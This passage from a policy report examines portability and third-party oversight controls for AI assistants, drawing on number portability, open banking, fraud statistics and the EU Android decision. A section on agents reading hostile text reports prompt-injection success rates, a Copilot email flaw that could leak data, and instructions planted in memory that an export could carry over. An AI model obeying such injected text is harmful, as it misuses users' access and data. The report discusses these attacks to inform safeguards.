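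Ofcom is cautious about attributing changes in switching to the reform. Some customers may have delayed switching until the new system started, which would inflate the first week's figures. From February 2020, operators also had to tell customers when their contracts were ending, and the pandemic followed soon afterwards. Ofcom looked for an effect on prices and found none, perhaps because making an existing right easier to use was too small a change to move them.

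The share of switchers who reported some difficulty rose from 46% in 2018 to 64% in 2022. Ofcom can't tell whether the new process caused any of this increase or whether it was due to lockdowns, which lengthened waiting times at call centres.

### A phone number and an assistant's memory

A mandate to transfer AI accounts would have to move something much less tidy than a phone number.

| | Phone number | Assistant's memory |
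|---|---|---|
| Form | A short string of digits that every network can read | Notes, chats and conclusions in each provider's own format |
| Copies | One operator serves it at a time | The old and new providers can both keep a copy |
| Where the record is | A system that competing operators share | Each provider's own servers |
| How to check the move | Ring the number | No agreed test |
| Who else relies on it | Everyone who has the number | Mostly the user |

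Only one operator can serve a phone number, so the old service stops when the new one starts. British operators can't charge for a notice period beyond that date. If the teacher moves her assistant's memory, however, she has to shut down the old service herself.

It is also harder to check whether an assistant's memory has moved successfully than whether a phone number has. A regulator could have checked whether operators met Lyons's five-day limit by timing how long test numbers took to ring on the new network. With memory, a provider could meet a five-day limit by sending an incomplete file on the fourth day, so the regulator would also have to check the file's contents. ChatGPT's export can take up to seven days, so it might miss the time limit as well.

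An agent's permissions are more like a phone number than its memory is. A permission such as "this agent may order groceries for this customer" is short, could take a standard form, and usually needs to apply to only one agent at a time. In principle, shops could check a shared register to see which agent currently acts for a customer, and switching agents would change only one entry. No such register exists for consumer agents. Whoever ran one could also see which services people use, which is more intrusive than knowing who their phone operator is.

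## Would a mandate make the market for AI assistants more competitive?

Governments opened customers' bank data to other firms partly to bring in new competitors, and investors responded quickly. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025) collected the open banking policies of 168 countries and tracked venture capital investment in fintech firms before and after countries adopted them.

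The main test covers 21 countries from 2011 to 2021. Babina and colleagues kept only countries with at least five such deals on record by 2010, because the data for the others are patchy. Countries adopted their policies in different years, so the test mostly compares adopters with countries in the same region that had not yet acted. After adoption, the number of deals rose by about 36% and the money invested more than doubled. For the median country, which had 19 deals a year worth $89 million in total, that means about seven more deals and an extra $125 million a year.

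Investment had not been growing faster in the adopting countries before the policies, and cryptocurrency firms, which have little use for bank data, saw no increase. The result comes from policies that forced banks to share data, which is encouraging for supporters of a mandate. But venture capital reflects what investors expect. The money arrived around the year a policy passed, before many customers could have used the new services, and a start-up can raise millions without taking any customers from banks.

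### Loans, deposits and prices

A British scheme for small businesses gives better evidence about customers. Since 2017 the nine largest banks have had to share a business's account records with other lenders if the business agrees and its annual sales are below £25 million. Babina and colleagues compared businesses on either side of that sales limit. In an average year 5.3% of them borrowed from a new lender, and the scheme raised that rate by 1.4 percentage points, or about a quarter. The effect appeared only among customers of the banks that had to share, and only lenders other than banks clearly gained. Interest costs also fell for businesses that borrowed from these new lenders. Businesses with no earlier loans gained nothing, probably because the shared records mainly helped those that already looked like safe borrowers.

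New firms also took business from banks elsewhere in Europe. In *Open Banking and Competition in Banks and Fintech*, Ma compared the same finance app in countries where its maker did and did not have permission to use open banking. Permission raised downloads by 17.4% and revenue by 19.5%. Companies probably seek permission where they already plan to expand, which could explain some of the gain, although Ma controlled for advertising and found no upward trend before permission.

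Ma then measured how closely each bank's app description resembled those of the authorised firms. Banks with more overlap lost 12.5% of their lending and 9.3% of their deposits compared with other banks. Larger banks accounted for nearly all of these losses.

There is much less evidence that prices fell. If the exposed banks had cut prices to keep customers, their interest margins should have shrunk, but Ma found that they grew slightly. In a model Babina and colleagues built to estimate the wider effects, average prices also barely changed, although customers gained from better products and more choice. In *Opening doors to open finance*, a review for the Bank for International Settlements, Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues (2026) call the early international evidence broadly positive but want more research on what the policies themselves caused.

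### How sharing could leave borrowers worse off

In theory, data sharing can even weaken competition if it widens the gap between competitors. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) models a bank and a financial technology lender that assess the same loan applicants imperfectly. When an applicant accepts the less accurate lender's offer, the reason may be that the other lender found a problem and rejected him. The less accurate lender therefore refuses some applicants who look creditworthy. The larger the accuracy gap, the more often it refuses and the more the other lender can charge.

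Before open banking, the bank is the stronger lender because it has the account records. If sharing those records brings a new lender up to roughly the bank's level, the two compete harder and good borrowers pay less. But if the new lender also has better software and data of its own, adding the bank's records could make it so much more accurate at judging borrowers that the bank competes for fewer of them, and interest rates end up higher than before.

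Consent doesn't fully protect people from this. A good borrower shares her records because refusing would make her look like a bad one. Lenders then assume that people who refuse are bad borrowers, so those who refuse only for privacy get worse terms too. In the worst case everyone loses, including the people who never shared anything. The harm disappears if several newcomers are about equally good, but it can persist if one is a giant technology company and the others are small start-ups.

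### Israel's bank-switching reform

Open banking has not led large numbers of people to switch banks. *The Impact of Bank Switching Costs* (Frenkel and Segev, 2026) cites a 2022 survey by the UK's financial regulator in which 6% of current account holders had switched in the previous three years. About two-thirds had kept the same account for more than a decade. These figures can't show how many would have switched without open banking, which was never designed to move accounts.

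Israel has had a system for switching banks since September 2021. A customer applies online to a new bank, which has seven business days to move her balance, standing orders, cards and investments. The system also redirects later payments from the old account to the new one. It is free for the customer and is the closest thing in banking to the transfer control.

Frenkel and Segev had records of every consumer bank account in the country. In the system's first year, a customer's old bank could block a move if the customer had an unpaid loan, so borrowers served as a comparison group. Among customers who could use the system, the share who switched each year rose from 0.6% to about 1.4%. Switching climbed for six months and then stayed at the higher level, which suggests that convenience mattered more than the publicity around the launch. Overdraft interest rates also fell for these customers,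 which matters because about 40% of the country's accounts are overdrawn at any time. The data did not include account fees or deposit rates.

In Israel, more than 98% of customers still stayed with their bank each year. Banks also cancelled about 18,000 transfer requests in the first year, 47% for technical reasons such as identification problems and 38% because of unpaid debts. Israel's experience supports a transfer mandate, but it also suggests that the rules on when a provider may refuse would matter a great deal.

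### The market in late 2026

The market for AI assistants looks more open than retail banking did. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all compete for consumers, and people can try most of their assistants for free. ChatGPT is probably the largest, but reliable market share figures are hard to find. Companies count users over different periods, and trackers that count website visits miss assistants built into phones and search pages.

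There also seems to be no reliable count of how many people use several assistants at once. Such a count would have to separate occasional use from dependence. The retired teacher might ask Gemini for a recipe because it is already on her phone, but only ChatGPT would be hard for her to leave, because that is where her saved memories, email connection and card are.

| What ties her to a provider | What she would lose by leaving | Which control would help |
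|---|---|---|
| Memory | An assistant that knows her habits | Export, transfer |
| Connected services | Working sign-ins and carefully chosen permissions | Transfer |
| Her phone | Quick access, and help that can see what is on the screen | None of the four |
| Subscription | The rest of the month, and any extras sold with it | None of the four |
| Her monitoring firm | A tested pause and spending limit | The same pause and limit interface at each provider |

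Memory gets the most attention. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a provider gains power because it can retrieve and combine years of shared history that the user has mostly forgotten. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a decision and the company cites old conversations she has no record of. They expect the imbalance to matter most in long relationships that cover many parts of a person's life, as a relationship with a household agent would. Their argument is entirely conceptual, and they don't measure how much memory discourages users from leaving.

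The phone may tie users to an assistant more strongly. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) lists what Google's own AI could do on Android phones that competitors could not. Holding down the home button opened Google's tools, which could see what was on the screen. Only the phone's default assistant could search the data that other apps store centrally, and Gemini had special channels for taking actions inside those apps. A user could install Claude on the same phone, but it would have less access to the screen and app data and could do less inside other apps.

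The Commission's Android decision should reduce this advantage in the EU, although the draft gave Google until January 2027 to make many of the changes. Scott Morton compares this with internet search, where Google paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default on phones and browsers, and competitors never got enough searches to catch up. She also thinks Google's partnership with Apple, announced in January 2026, may need investigating. If she is right that phones largely determine which assistant people use, a mandate for export and transfer would not address the main obstacle to competition.

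Nobody appears to have published a causal estimate of how strongly any of these ties keeps people with their current assistant. Researchers could produce one by paying 2,000 regular ChatGPT users to spend a month with another assistant, transferring memory and connections for half of them and starting the rest with none. If many more of the first group stayed with the new assistant after the payments ended, that would show that losing memory and connections deters people from switching. Google may already have some relevant data because it launched its chat import tool in some countries before others, though those countries also differ in many other ways.

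### How transfer and export could increase competition

A transfer right would increase competition only if users learned that another assistant suited them better and could switch to it successfully. Enough of them would then have to leave, or seem likely to leave, for their old provider to improve its service or cut its prices.

People who never compare assistants won't switch, however easy it is, but even a small increase in switching could matter to a new company. If a mandate raised yearly switching by 0.8 percentage points, as in Israeli banking, almost 10 million more people a year would leave a service with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The comparison is rough, since many assistant users have less to move than bank customers do and probably switch more often already.

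The last step, from easier switching to better terms for all customers, is the most likely to fail. When British mobile customers could request a switching code by text, many used it to get a better deal from their existing operator. An AI provider could similarly offer three free months to anyone who starts a transfer and change nothing for everyone else. The benefits would go mainly to people confident enough to threaten to leave. The fall in Israeli overdraft rates suggests that some gains can spread further, but this is less likely if a company can tell which customers are likely to leave.

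Export could also help by making it easier to use two assistants. If the teacher's history went continuously to a small company that specialised in travel, she could ask its assistant to book her trains and use ChatGPT for everything else. The small company would only have to be better than ChatGPT at travel. Similarly, most UK Open Banking customers added an app and kept their bank. The growth in venture capital is most relevant here, because it shows that investors will fund companies whose products rely on data from a larger company.

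This could fail if the small company couldn't understand the export or if the teacher didn't want a second company to know so much about her. The provider could also add a competent travel service to its own assistant, and she might see no reason to bother.

### A market for oversight

Being able to pause an agent or cap its spending gives customers little reason to change provider. A mandate would mainly allow new companies to sell independent oversight. A monitoring firm that could use the same interface at every large provider would build its software once and spread the cost over far more customers. Without a common interface, it would need a separate agreement with each provider, and any of them could refuse.

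Oversight might also help smaller AI providers. Few US adults trust AI to handle transactions for them, and people may be even more wary of a company they have never heard of. The teacher might try an unknown shopping agent if a firm she already trusted could limit it to £50 and stop it at any time. The oversight firm's reputation would then partly make up for the new provider's lack of one.

It is unclear who would pay for independent monitoring, since few people would seek it out. A provider could also offer a basic version for free, which would satisfy most users and leave independent firms with only the most worried ones.

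Independent firms may not stay independent either. Mansour found that Swedish financial technology firms started out competing directly with banks, found this costly and unsustainable, and turned to partnerships. That might be sensible for a payment app, but a monitoring firm that got most of its customers through OpenAI would have a reason not to pause OpenAI's agents too often. Banks depend less on AI providers, which is another reason to expect them to take most of this market.

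### Would providers invest less in memory?

Opponents can reasonably argue that a company won't spend heavily on something it has to hand to its competitors. If every improvement to ChatGPT's memory also made it easier to leave for Claude with a detailed profile, OpenAI might put the money elsewhere. Providers may also offer free accounts partly because they expect to earn money from users who stay, just as telephone companies offered discounts to customers they hoped to lock in. A mandate could therefore make free accounts less generous.

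Supporters can reply that the user supplied most of the information herself. The new provider would get the old assistant's notes about her but not the software that decides when a note is relevant, so the old provider would keep much of its advantage. Several companies can also use the same data at once without using it up. Babina and colleagues cite a model by Jones and Tonetti in which a company hoards data that would improve products in order to keep competitors out. This is a reason to give consumers control of the data instead.

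Open banking provides little evidence on this point. Ma found that, after the pandemic lockdowns began, app makers that used open banking updated their existing apps more often than others did, but did not launch more new apps. These app makers were mostly companies that received data. The banks that supplied it already had to keep account records, whereas an AI provider could decide to store less. The objection is strongest for the conclusions a provider draws about its users, because it has paid to produce them. A mandate that covered only what users had said, stored or chosen would protect more of that investment, but the teacher's new assistant would have less information about her.

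### Would Google gain the most?

Google is unusually well placed to use data that people move out of ChatGPT. If a user moved her entire history to Gemini, Google could combine it with her email, calendar, maps and searches. A start-up that received the same history would have no other data about her to add. This is the kind of imbalance that He and colleagues warn about, in which sharing data gives one newcomer a large lead over everyone else.

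The lending model only partly applies to AI assistants. In that model, the harm comes from lenders refusing applicants for fear of being left with bad ones. An assistant company has no similar reason to turn customers away, and little reason to think badly of someone who keeps her history private. The general point about unequal competitors still applies, and the evidence is mixed. In Ma's study, start-ups gained more than established financial technology firms, and large banks lost the most. But the market may have become more concentrated when Hong Kong let people keep their phone numbers after switching carriers. Large online services have also been better than small ones at importing data.

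Regulators could stop the largest companies from receiving transferred data. The EU's Data Act already bars gatekeepers from receiving data from connected products, such as cars and household appliances, at a user's request. But the same rule for assistants would prevent the teacher from moving her assistant's memory to Gemini, even if she thought Gemini was the best assistant.

Another option is to let users move their data both to and from Google. The Digital Markets Act already allows Europeans to share their Google Search history with other companies. A start-up could therefore ask a new customer for both her ChatGPT memory and her search history, which would narrow Google's lead. American law has no general equivalent, so a US mandate that covered only assistants would be more likely to help Google most.

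### Is it too early for a standard?

Assistants may store memory very differently in a few years. A regulator that required one format now could discourage better designs or force every provider to maintain an old format that nobody would otherwise use.

Delaying a mandate also carries risks. Scott Morton argues that AI markets could tip towards one company very quickly, and that EU and US authorities spent more than a decade trying to limit Google's power in search, largely without success. Her case for acting early concerns access to phone features that Google's own services already use. The same case is harder to make for a memory format that no large provider has adopted.

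AI agents may make the choice of format less important. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, point out that agents can translate between data formats, write the code that connects two services, and use websites built for people. On WebArena, a test of practical tasks on websites, the best success rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%. The teacher's new agent might sign in to her old account and copy everything it could find into the new one. If that worked reliably, it would weaken the case for both a mandate and a standard.

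An agent can copy only the data that a user's old provider shows her, and it would need to sign in as her to do it. Many companies' terms forbid this kind of automated access. Marro and Torr warn that users could become locked in to whichever agent software makes the connections. So for an assistant's memory of a user, requiring providers to hand over complete, well-documented data looks safer than requiring a particular format. Regulators could more safely set early standards for the short commands that pause an agent or cap its spending.

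## What can go wrong when outsiders hold the controls?

Number portability lowered phone bills in most of the markets economists studied, but it also gave thieves another way to steal a phone number. Banks, email companies and shops often text a code to confirm who is signing in, so a thief who receives someone's texts can reset their passwords and get into their accounts.

### Stolen phone numbers

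The thief usually pretends to be the customer and asks the operator to move her number. In a port-out fraud, the number moves to a different operator, while in a SIM swap it moves to a SIM card in the thief's phone on the same operator. Either way, the customer's phone loses its signal, and she may blame the network while the thief is accessing her bank account.

The FBI counts complaints about SIM swaps in the United States. The 2022 figures below come from its *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and the rest from its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

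| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,026 | $72.7 million | $35,900 |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

Reported losses fell by about three-quarters in three years. Actual losses are higher, because many victims never complain to the FBI. The figures are also a poor measure of the harm that portability causes, because a SIM swap doesn't depend on it.

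The FCC adopted rules against both frauds in late 2023. According to the Federal Register (2023), operators must securely confirm a customer's identity before moving her number, and notify her immediately when anyone requests a move. A law firm's summary, HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port-Out Requests* (2023), also lists an account lock, staff training, record-keeping and a procedure for failed identity checks.

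Operators may still not have to follow these rules. Some of the rules needed clearance from the White House budget office. TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024) reports that the FCC postponed the whole package in July 2024, three days before operators had to comply, until that review ended. Three industry groups had requested the delay. The FCC appears not to have announced a new compliance date since. The fall in losses therefore probably has other causes, such as banks replacing texted codes with approval in an app.

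Britain lets mobile customers switch providers by text, which is convenient but also lets anyone holding a customer's unlocked phone switch her account. A right to transfer an AI account would have the same weakness. The account lock would be worth copying here, because a lock that only the customer could lift would reduce this risk.

Stolen phone numbers also make notices less reliable. If a thief has the retired teacher's number, the thief gets the provider's text about a change to her agent's spending limit. The provider should use at least two channels, such as a text and an alert in its app.

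### Scams that get past a strong login

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that payments that go through PSD2's two-part identity check have lower fraud rates. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply.

Criminals can still persuade customers to make payments themselves. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reports that losses from card details used remotely, mostly online, fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023. Losses from scams in which customers sent the money themselves rose from £354 million in 2018 to £583 million in 2021, then fell to £451 million in 2024. This is consistent with criminals switching to deceiving customers, although the pandemic also moved much of daily life online. Remote card fraud rose again in 2024, to £400 million,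 partly because criminals talked customers into giving them their one-time codes.

The headline British and European figures don't separate payments started by a third party from other bank transfers, so they can't show whether open banking payments are safer or riskier than the rest.

The FBI recorded $2.1 billion in losses to fake technical and customer support in 2025, over 120 times the losses from SIM swaps. People aged 60 and over accounted for about two-thirds of the losses to fake support in 2024. The scammer typically claims to be fixing a problem and asks for access to the victim's computer or accounts.

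Scammers could pose as authorised third parties. A caller could tell the teacher that her agent has been hacked and talk her through approving his firm as its monitor. She would sign in on the provider's real page with her own fingerprint, and every technical check would pass. Licensing third parties would make this harder, but a scammer could still take over a licensed firm.

### Misuse of each control

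The damage depends on the control and on who misuses it.

| Control | A thief could | A careless firm could | An abusive relative could | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Switch off an agent that watches for fraud | Stop thousands of agents through a software fault | Cut her off from a service she needs | Notice on two channels, automatic expiry, and a resume button that only she can use |
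| Spending limit | Raise the cap before stealing | Type £6,000 instead of £600 | Set it to zero | Outsiders can only lower it, and not below a minimum she has chosen |
| Export | Take years of conversations for blackmail | Collect more than it needs, then leak it | Read what she has said about him | An activity record without conversations by default, and a delay and second confirmation for anything more |
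| Transfer | Move her agent to an account he controls | Switch her without clear consent | Move her to an account he manages | A transfer lock, a delay, and an old account that she can restore for a month |

British gambling sites already make spending limits easier to lower than to raise. When a customer lowers a deposit limit, the site must apply the change as soon as it can. An increase has to wait 24 hours, and the customer must then confirm it. If the teacher's provider followed the same rule, a thief who broke into her monitoring firm could lower her £600 limit but not raise it, and a thief who had her password would have to wait a day to raise it.

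Delaying a pause would defeat its purpose, so the safeguards have to apply after it takes effect. Suppose the agent orders the teacher's repeat prescription, and a false alarm stops it on the Friday before a bank holiday. She might not worry if a notice said only that her agent had been paused, but she probably would if it said that the agent will not order her tablets tomorrow. The provider could also end the pause after 24 hours unless she or the firm renewed it, and limit how many times the firm could do so.

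Safeguards on an export have to apply before the data leaves, because nobody can take back a copied conversation. The provider could hold a request for a user's full history for two days and ask the user to confirm it again from a device they already use. This would also delay people who really want to leave, and a provider could use security as an excuse to delay them longer. A fixed maximum wait would limit that.

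Legitimate companies, as well as thieves, can make unwanted transfers. In the 1990s, some American telephone companies switched customers to their own long-distance service without permission, a practice called slamming. Under the FCC's rules, a slammed customer who hasn't paid owes nothing for the first 30 days. If she has paid, the company that switched her must give her chosen company 150% of the charges, a third of which goes to her. A similar penalty would discourage an AI provider from hiding consent to a transfer in a free trial.

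### Abuse within families

Someone who lives with the user can get past many of these safeguards. He may know her PIN, have set up her account, or be standing beside her when she approves his access. A fingerprint can confirm that she is the person agreeing, but not that she feels able to refuse. A survey by the British charity Surviving Economic Abuse found that about one in seven women had experienced economic abuse from a partner or former partner in the previous year.

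One-way controls work well against thieves, but they can help an abuser, because economic abuse often involves restriction. A husband with permission to lower his wife's spending limit could leave her unable to buy a train ticket. If he could see what her agent did, he might learn that she had booked a solicitor or looked for a flat. A minimum limit and a power to resume the agent would help her only if she could use them without his finding out.

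The same access might protect someone else. A daughter whose father has dementia may need to see the payments he hides from her because a scammer has told him to keep them secret. Software can't reliably distinguish her from the controlling husband. Powers of attorney and court-appointed deputies are a partial legal answer, since they give one person authority over another's affairs under some supervision. An AI provider could require one of these before letting a relative apply a control that the user couldn't undo. A relative with ordinary permission would have weaker powers, which the user could withdraw at any time without anyone else's agreement.

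Withdrawing access can also be dangerous. If the provider immediately tells the husband that he has lost access, he may realize that she is planning to leave. But an honest carer who is never told may believe that he is still watching over his mother's account. Apple added Safety Check to iPhones in 2022. It lets someone at risk use one screen to review and stop what she shares with people and apps, and warns her that others may notice. A provider could similarly let the user choose when a relative is told, while telling a professional firm immediately.

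Gardner and Inserra (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, support the idea behind Sammy's Law but object to a clause that would let safety firms disclose a child's data to anyone able to prevent a serious, imminent threat. They expect firms to report jokes to the police for fear of lawsuits, and would permit these disclosures only to a parent or guardian. This limit would reduce false reports, but would leave a firm with nobody to tell if the parent were the threat.

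They also point out that a firm monitoring one child's account would see messages from other children who had never agreed to be monitored. The teacher's monitoring firm would have the same problem if it read her inbox, so an activity record should list the agent's actions but not the emails that prompted them.

### One firm with millions of tokens

A firm that operates controls for many people holds an access token for each of them, so a thief who breaks into the firm can get into many accounts at once. In August 2025, hackers stole tokens from Drift, a chatbot service that companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy data. The databases accepted the hackers' requests because the tokens were genuine. Google's security team estimated that the theft could affect more than 700 organisations.

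Gardner and Inserra argue that a mandated interface creates another target. They cite the 2023 breach of a T-Mobile interface, which exposed data from 37 million accounts, and Cambridge Analytica's collection of data on 87 million Facebook users. Both companies had chosen to build their interfaces, so the examples show that interfaces can fail on a large scale, but not that mandated ones fail more often. The researchers add that a government unable to read encrypted messages might subpoena them from the safety firm.

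A trustworthy firm can also make a large mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (Năsulea and Năsulea, 2026) uses this example to show that even a vetted company can cause widespread failures if it has deep access to other people's systems. A monitoring firm might similarly introduce a bad detection rule that pauses a million agents on the last shopping day before Christmas. The provider could refuse an unusual burst of pauses, but it would then also block the firm's response to a real attack on that scale. It would be safer to carry out the pauses, ask the firm to confirm them, and make it easy for each user to resume.

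Access will probably become concentrated, as it did in open banking among a few firms in Australia and a few aggregators in the United States. Spreading the same users over 50 firms would limit the damage from any one breach, but all 50 would need to be secured, and some would be small and badly run.

Each firm's permissions matter more than its size. If the teacher's firm can only pause agents and lower limits, a thief who gets in could disrupt a million people's shopping but couldn't read their conversations. If AI providers checked the firm's digital certificate with every request, as banks do, a stolen token should be useless on its own. Providers could also issue a separate token for exporting data, so that stolen pause tokens wouldn't expose any.

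### Agents that read hostile text

Prompt injection can lead an agent to misuse the access it holds. Năsulea and Năsulea note that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit security group, ranked it the top vulnerability of language-model applications in 2025. When Anthropic tested its browser agent that August, 23.6% of simulated attacks succeeded without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1% for a newer model, which it still considered a meaningful risk. Agents have improved since, but an attacker can try many times, and even a small failure rate matters when millions of people use the same agent.

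In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could have let an outsider's email lead the assistant to reveal a company's private data. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no customers affected. A vendor's survey that Năsulea and Năsulea cite found that only 14.4% of organisations had deployed their agents with full security approval.

Control interfaces could reduce the harm by capping an agent's losses or pausing it. They could also add to the harm if the monitoring firm uses AI. The firm's model would read a record of what the teacher's agent had seen and done, so the text that misled her agent might mislead the monitor too. The firm could avoid this by having ordinary code act on simple facts, such as the amount and the recipient. If its model could only pause an agent or lower a cap, the worst result of a hijacking would be a false alarm.

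Exporting an assistant's memory to a new provider could also transfer an instruction that someone planted in that memory months earlier. The new assistant should treat imported notes as information about the user, not as commands, and show the user any that would change what it is allowed to do.

### The security dispute over Android

The most developed security case against opening AI systems to outsiders concerns the EU's Android decision. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), a post signed by 12 security specialists, sets out Google's objections. Several signatories work for companies that test and certify products, so they might benefit from stricter vetting, though their warnings could still be right.

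Google complains that the decision protects only some of the sensitive features. Any app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen content without vetting, according to the two Google directors. Where vetting does apply, users could bypass it, and a scammer could talk them through the steps. Outside certifiers could approve an assistant without Google examining it, and hostile text might then take over an assistant with deep access to the phone.

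In its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission again replies that the Digital Markets Act allows protective steps if they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Users decide which assistants get access to which features. For five especially sensitive features, including controlling other apps and reading the data they store, Google may also set objective conditions on privacy, security and integrity. Assistants can apply for certification from 1 May 2027 and must get an answer within four weeks. Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features.

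The objection about certifiers looks the weakest. Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications, and appoints the body that hears appeals, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026). It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. The analysis criticises the decision for giving Google too much control over its competitors. Some conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are hard for a regulator to test. In its earlier decision on Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper exclude others merely because it didn't trust them.

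The objections about the microphone and the bypass are stronger. The Commission's list of features that Google may vet does not include live microphone, camera or screen data. The Commission promises competitors access on the same consent terms as Google, but a consent screen does little to protect someone when a scammer on the phone is telling her what to press. Google may still be able to restrict access under its general right to protect the system. The Commission has said that protective measures are allowed, but how far that right extends is still unclear.

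Google's figures don't settle the dispute either. Its post puts scam losses at roughly 1% of the world's output, although the $442 billion it cites is closer to 0.4%. Both figures cover all kinds of fraud, so they don't measure how much more fraud the decision would cause. Google hasn't yet had to open the features, so neither side can point to a record of incidents.

Năsulea and Năsulea, who wrote before the final decision, see a contradiction between the Digital Markets Act and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires products to limit access to what is necessary. The conflict seems smaller than they suggest, because an assistant that books taxis in other apps needs some access to those apps, and the disagreement is over how much. They proposed basic access for all apps and certification for deeper access, which is close to what the Commission adopted for the five features. Their concern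 that rights written for today's assistants will pass to more autonomous ones still applies.

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker. Google argues that the decision would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for European users, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*.

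### Who pays after a loss

Under PSD2, if someone takes money from the teacher's account without her authorisation, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next working day, even if a payment firm started the payment. The bank can recover the money from the payment firm if the firm was at fault, and the firm has to show that its own systems worked properly. Payment firms must carry insurance or a similar guarantee to cover such claims. The UK kept these rules after Brexit. The customer may have to bear a small initial amount of the loss if a thief used her lost or stolen card, or the whole loss if she was grossly negligent.

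A scam victim has usually authorised the payment, so rules that refund unauthorised payments don't help her. Since 7 October 2024, the UK has required payment firms to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving firm a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. Firms may deduct up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

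The EU's planned replacement for PSD2 would add a narrower right for people deceived by someone posing as their bank. The European Commission defines this fraud as impersonating an employee of the customer's own payment company. That definition would not cover a caller who claimed to work for the teacher's AI provider or monitoring firm.

These rules fit some losses involving agents much better than others. The table assumes that the teacher pays by bank transfer in the UK.

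| What happened | Who would probably pay first | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a payment firm's stolen token to take £150 | Her bank | Little |
| A caller posing as her monitoring firm persuaded her to send him £2,000 | Her bank, which recovers half from the receiving firm | Whether she was grossly negligent |
| Her agent bought an unwanted railcard within its limit | She would, unless the seller gave a refund | Whether the AI provider owes her anything |
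| A fake shop misled her agent into paying £140 within its limit | Unclear | Whether she authorised the payment, and whether anyone deceived her |
| The provider was slow to pause the agent, and it kept buying | Unclear | How quickly a pause must take effect |
| Her monitoring firm leaked her conversations | The firm, if she could prove a breach and harm | How much a leaked conversation is worth |

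The fake shop is the hardest case for existing law. The bank could argue that the teacher authorised the payment when she approved the agent's limit. The scam rule protects customers whom a fraudster deceives, but this fraudster deceived her agent while she was asleep, so she might get nothing under either rule. Her protection would depend on the payment method, which the agent might have chosen. If it had used her credit card, she could probably have claimed from the card company, which in the UK shares the seller's liability for most purchases over £100.

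A rule for control interfaces could follow PSD2 and make the AI provider refund purchases that left its servers after it had received a valid pause, with a short allowance for payments in progress. The provider could recover the money from the monitoring firm if the firm had sent the request incorrectly. Both claims would need time-stamped records. If a pause was sent at 11.00 and a payment was made at 11.02, a court would struggle to decide who was liable without evidence of when the pause arrived.

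Liability also affects how the monitoring firm behaves. If it had to pay for every bad purchase it missed, it would probably pause agents at the slightest doubt, just as Gardner and Inserra expect child-safety firms to report too much. If it never had to pay, it might monitor carelessly. Sammy's Law would give platforms liability protections for the interfaces it requires, which could make the safety firm the main target for lawsuits. A small firm that leaked two million customers' conversations would owe £200 million even at £100 each. It could pay that only through insurance, and an insurer might charge far more to cover a firm that stores conversations than one that can only pause agents.

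## Could voluntary standards do the job, and if not, how should a mandate be written?

Over the past two years, AI companies have written common standards for connecting agents to other software and to each other, without being legally obliged to. If those standards came to include the four controls, regulators would have little left to require.

### The standards that companies are writing

The most widely used voluntary standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects assistants to services such as email and calendars. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and a year later gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the adopters (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The project's blog reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July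 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads overstate the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but the list of adopters shows that rival providers will share a standard when it suits them.

In MCP the assistant sends requests, and a connected service, such as a supermarket, answers them. Since the July 2026 version, a service can run a long job in the background and give the assistant a reference for checking on the job or cancelling it. The service can also stop to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the service may ask only while handling a request, so that users don't get prompts for no apparent reason.

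The retired teacher's monitoring firm has no role in any of this. A firm watching for a second railcard would want a list of every job in progress, but the new version dropped the command that provided it because the designers could no longer safely limit what the list would show.

MCP does give businesses some outside control. An employer can use its own sign-in system to decide which services its employees' assistants may connect to. Requests sent over the web must now also carry a label naming the operation and the tool, so software between the assistant and the service can refuse a purchase without reading the request's contents. The teacher's firm could run such a checkpoint if her provider let her route her connections through it, but the checkpoint would miss anything the agent did in an ordinary web browser.

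Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one company's agent find another's and hand it a task. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that Huawei's phone assistant uses it to pass jobs to apps. A2A's signed "agent cards", which prove who runs an agent, would help a provider recognise a genuine monitoring firm. But A2A concerns the two agents that share a task, and the foundation describes no way for a third party chosen by the customer to halt either of them.

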